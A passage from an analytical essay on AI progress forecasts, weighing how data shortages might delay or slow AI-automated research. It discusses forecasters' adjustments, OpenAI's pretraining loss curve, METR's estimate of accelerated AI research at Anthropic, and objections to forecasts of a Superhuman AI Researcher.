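- Software improves too. If its efficiency triples every year, they fall to about 18 and 24 months. But some of that tripling probably comes from better data, so this risks counting data twice.
- Leading models don't start from the Chinchilla ratio. Patel and Han write that they are up to 100 times overtrained by that standard, which leaves more to gain from extra parameters.
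- The calculation has no reinforcement learning in it, and nothing about what a model with half the reducible loss could do.

### The adjustments forecasters have published

Published forecasts rarely show how much their data assumption affects the result. The closest thing to a figure is an adjustment that Eli Lifland made by hand in December 2025. With his parameters, the AI Futures Project's model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved the median to mid 2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for data bottlenecks that it leaves out.

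He didn't divide the roughly 18 months between them. He had a good reason to lengthen his forecast even apart from data, because he had done the same with the previous model and later thought the longer date looked more accurate. He expected data to add "a bit", at least where synthetic data is hard to fully rely on. So the part due to data could be anything from a few weeks to most of the 18 months. For comparison, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 in the running example adds 17 months.

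Lifland also adjusted the speed of takeoff, but in the other direction. He raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. His biggest reasons, which didn't include data, were that AI would also automate chip production and the wider economy, and that researchers could switch to work that needs less compute.

The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues lists no separate adjustment for data. The forecasters did start simulating the training run needed to apply software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder was now January 2030, Halstead's was January 2029 and Kokotajlo's was November 2027. Lifland's date had moved by two and a half years in eight months, considerably more than his combined adjustment for model error and data.

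### Delay, a slower pace or no acceleration

If compute can make up for a shortage of data, the shortage delays when AI reaches a given capability. The length of the delay depends on how much extra compute it takes to replace the missing data, as in the table above.

After AI takes over the research, a data shortage can also slow each round of improvement. Progress still accelerates if the shortage slows every round by the same proportion. But if generating data or retraining takes a fixed amount of time, the time between generations can't fall below that amount.

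Acceleration ends only if data lowers r, the returns to research effort, below 1. This happens if AI can't reproduce a large enough share s of past progress, or if improving the data gets harder fast enough with each doubling of software efficiency.

A forecaster can easily get one of these right and another wrong. A constant q of 0.1 delays the date by well over a year but leaves r unchanged. If r is 1.2, an s of 20% would end acceleration even if AI took over the research on schedule.

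### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use the measure in shared safety standards. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

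*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from a loss of 0.76 to OpenAI's window takes five to six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

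The rate a forecaster should extrapolate depends on why progress slowed or sped up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have attributed that plateau to a shortage of data. Loss later fell, so OpenAI had not reached a permanent limit. The drop alone doesn't show how the company got past the plateau, because larger runs, better algorithms, newly acquired text and generated text would all lower the loss.

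gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs neither a data wall nor AI researchers. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. Part of the drop would then be catching up, and the long-run average would be a better guide than the recent slope. If the model at 0.76 dates from about November 2026, loss has fallen by about 0.04 a year since GPT-4 came out, which puts the window one and a half to two years away.

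One also can't infer the inputs from the loss, because nobody knows how much of the loss is reducible. The exponents in the running example were fitted to web text, but they give a sense of the problem. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 7 times the compute, with data growing to match, if the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code is 0.4, and to about 125 times if it is 0.65.

The choice of test also complicates matters, because training on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would probably lower this loss more than it improved the model elsewhere. The sample is also small, and Mowshowitz says the figures might not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

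### Progress that loss doesn't measure

Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published the company's loss curve in December. The omission is large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

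In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with downloadable weights whose base versions had equal loss. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. These models' scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models.

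OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in early December that this could be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

Separating pretraining from later training helps show which data shortage matters, but it doesn't separate data from algorithms, because each stage has its own data. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers. If so, the shortage of text in the running example would barely affect the date, and the supply of environments and reliable graders would matter far more.

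### The pace at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025.

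That guess separates AI's contribution from everything else, but it doesn't estimate how much came from data. If Claude writes a better filter for training text, for example, the improvement comes from both AI and data. METR's staff reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but Bot Mutiny's account doesn't mention figures on data.

The speed-up METR measured fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The second explanation would mean that differences in training material affect the measured pace.

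*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against an imminent data shortage at Anthropic. Outsiders can't assess how strong it is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

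In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a different explanation for the same numbers. OpenAI's capability scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, much of the speed-up was a one-time gain from a new kind of training that depends on practice tasks.

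Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some support for this. Three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth did not. It is based on a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that kind of setting. An improvement in general methods should have shown up on that test too. However, developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and the compute used for answering within the same few months, so Epoch AI can't cleanly separate their effects.

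dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and saw a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. A jump of that kind would come from a bigger training run, with whatever extra data it used.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt, and credited the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. That explanation separates compute from automation, but "organisational investment" could easily include spending on data. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, has since said in an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in recent gains.

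Of the evidence discussed here, only Patel and Han's experiment varies data and model design separately. It used small models, with public data and recipes up to 2025, so it can't explain a change that happened inside two companies in 2026. Patel and Han warn that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data turned out to add little, but say they have no active reason to expect that.

### The November forecasts

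Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and the METR report was the biggest reason. They now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

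They estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. (METR's figures imply about the same, since 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.7.) Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to find a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
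| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up software research for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods has a separate data input. The last four extrapolate trends from periods when developers were also improving their data. The first keeps the assumption that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress, so in every simulation that passes the filter, data progress has sped up along with algorithmic progress and continues to do so.

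A rough calculation shows how far this assumption could move the date. The straight-line method puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July 2027, eight months after the forecast. If a third of the current pace comes from better data, and that part stops at once while the rest continues unchanged, the remaining progress takes 8 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 12 months, and the date moves to November 2027. If the share is two-thirds, as in Patel and Han's experiment, the date moves to November 2028. The delay would be longer if new algorithms helped less without new data.

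Even a complete halt in data progress might move this forecast by less than a year and a half, but it could have a much larger effect on what happens after the forecast date. If AI couldn't restart that part of the progress, losing a third of it would be enough to prevent acceleration at an r of 1.2, even though the date would move by only four months.

### Naam's objection

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these forecasts start from an overestimate of what AI can do now. Extrapolating METR's time horizons through the ECI gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best model in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for AI in its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal figure also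 grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Training environments favour these tasks for the same reason, so the gap is about what one would expect if AI lacked data on messy work. If that is the cause, using more compute on the same kinds of task wouldn't close the gap. But his figures don't show whether it is. A model might also fail because nobody told it something every employee knows, or because staff give it harder jobs as it improves.

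The best reply is that takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up research, not directly on how long it can work alone. A model that reliably finishes only short jobs can still save a lot of time if researchers give it thousands of them. Cotra supports this with the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress that is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and is plausibly so because of AI. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two, and he strongly objects to the redactions that keep the best evidence private.

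This reply rebuts the claim that internal task lengths refute the November forecasts, most of which no longer rely on time horizons. It is less convincing about the final progress needed to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher. At Anthropic, AI has sped up research while people still handle the parts it does badly. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do those parts too, and developers have the fewest recorded examples and the least reliable graders for them.
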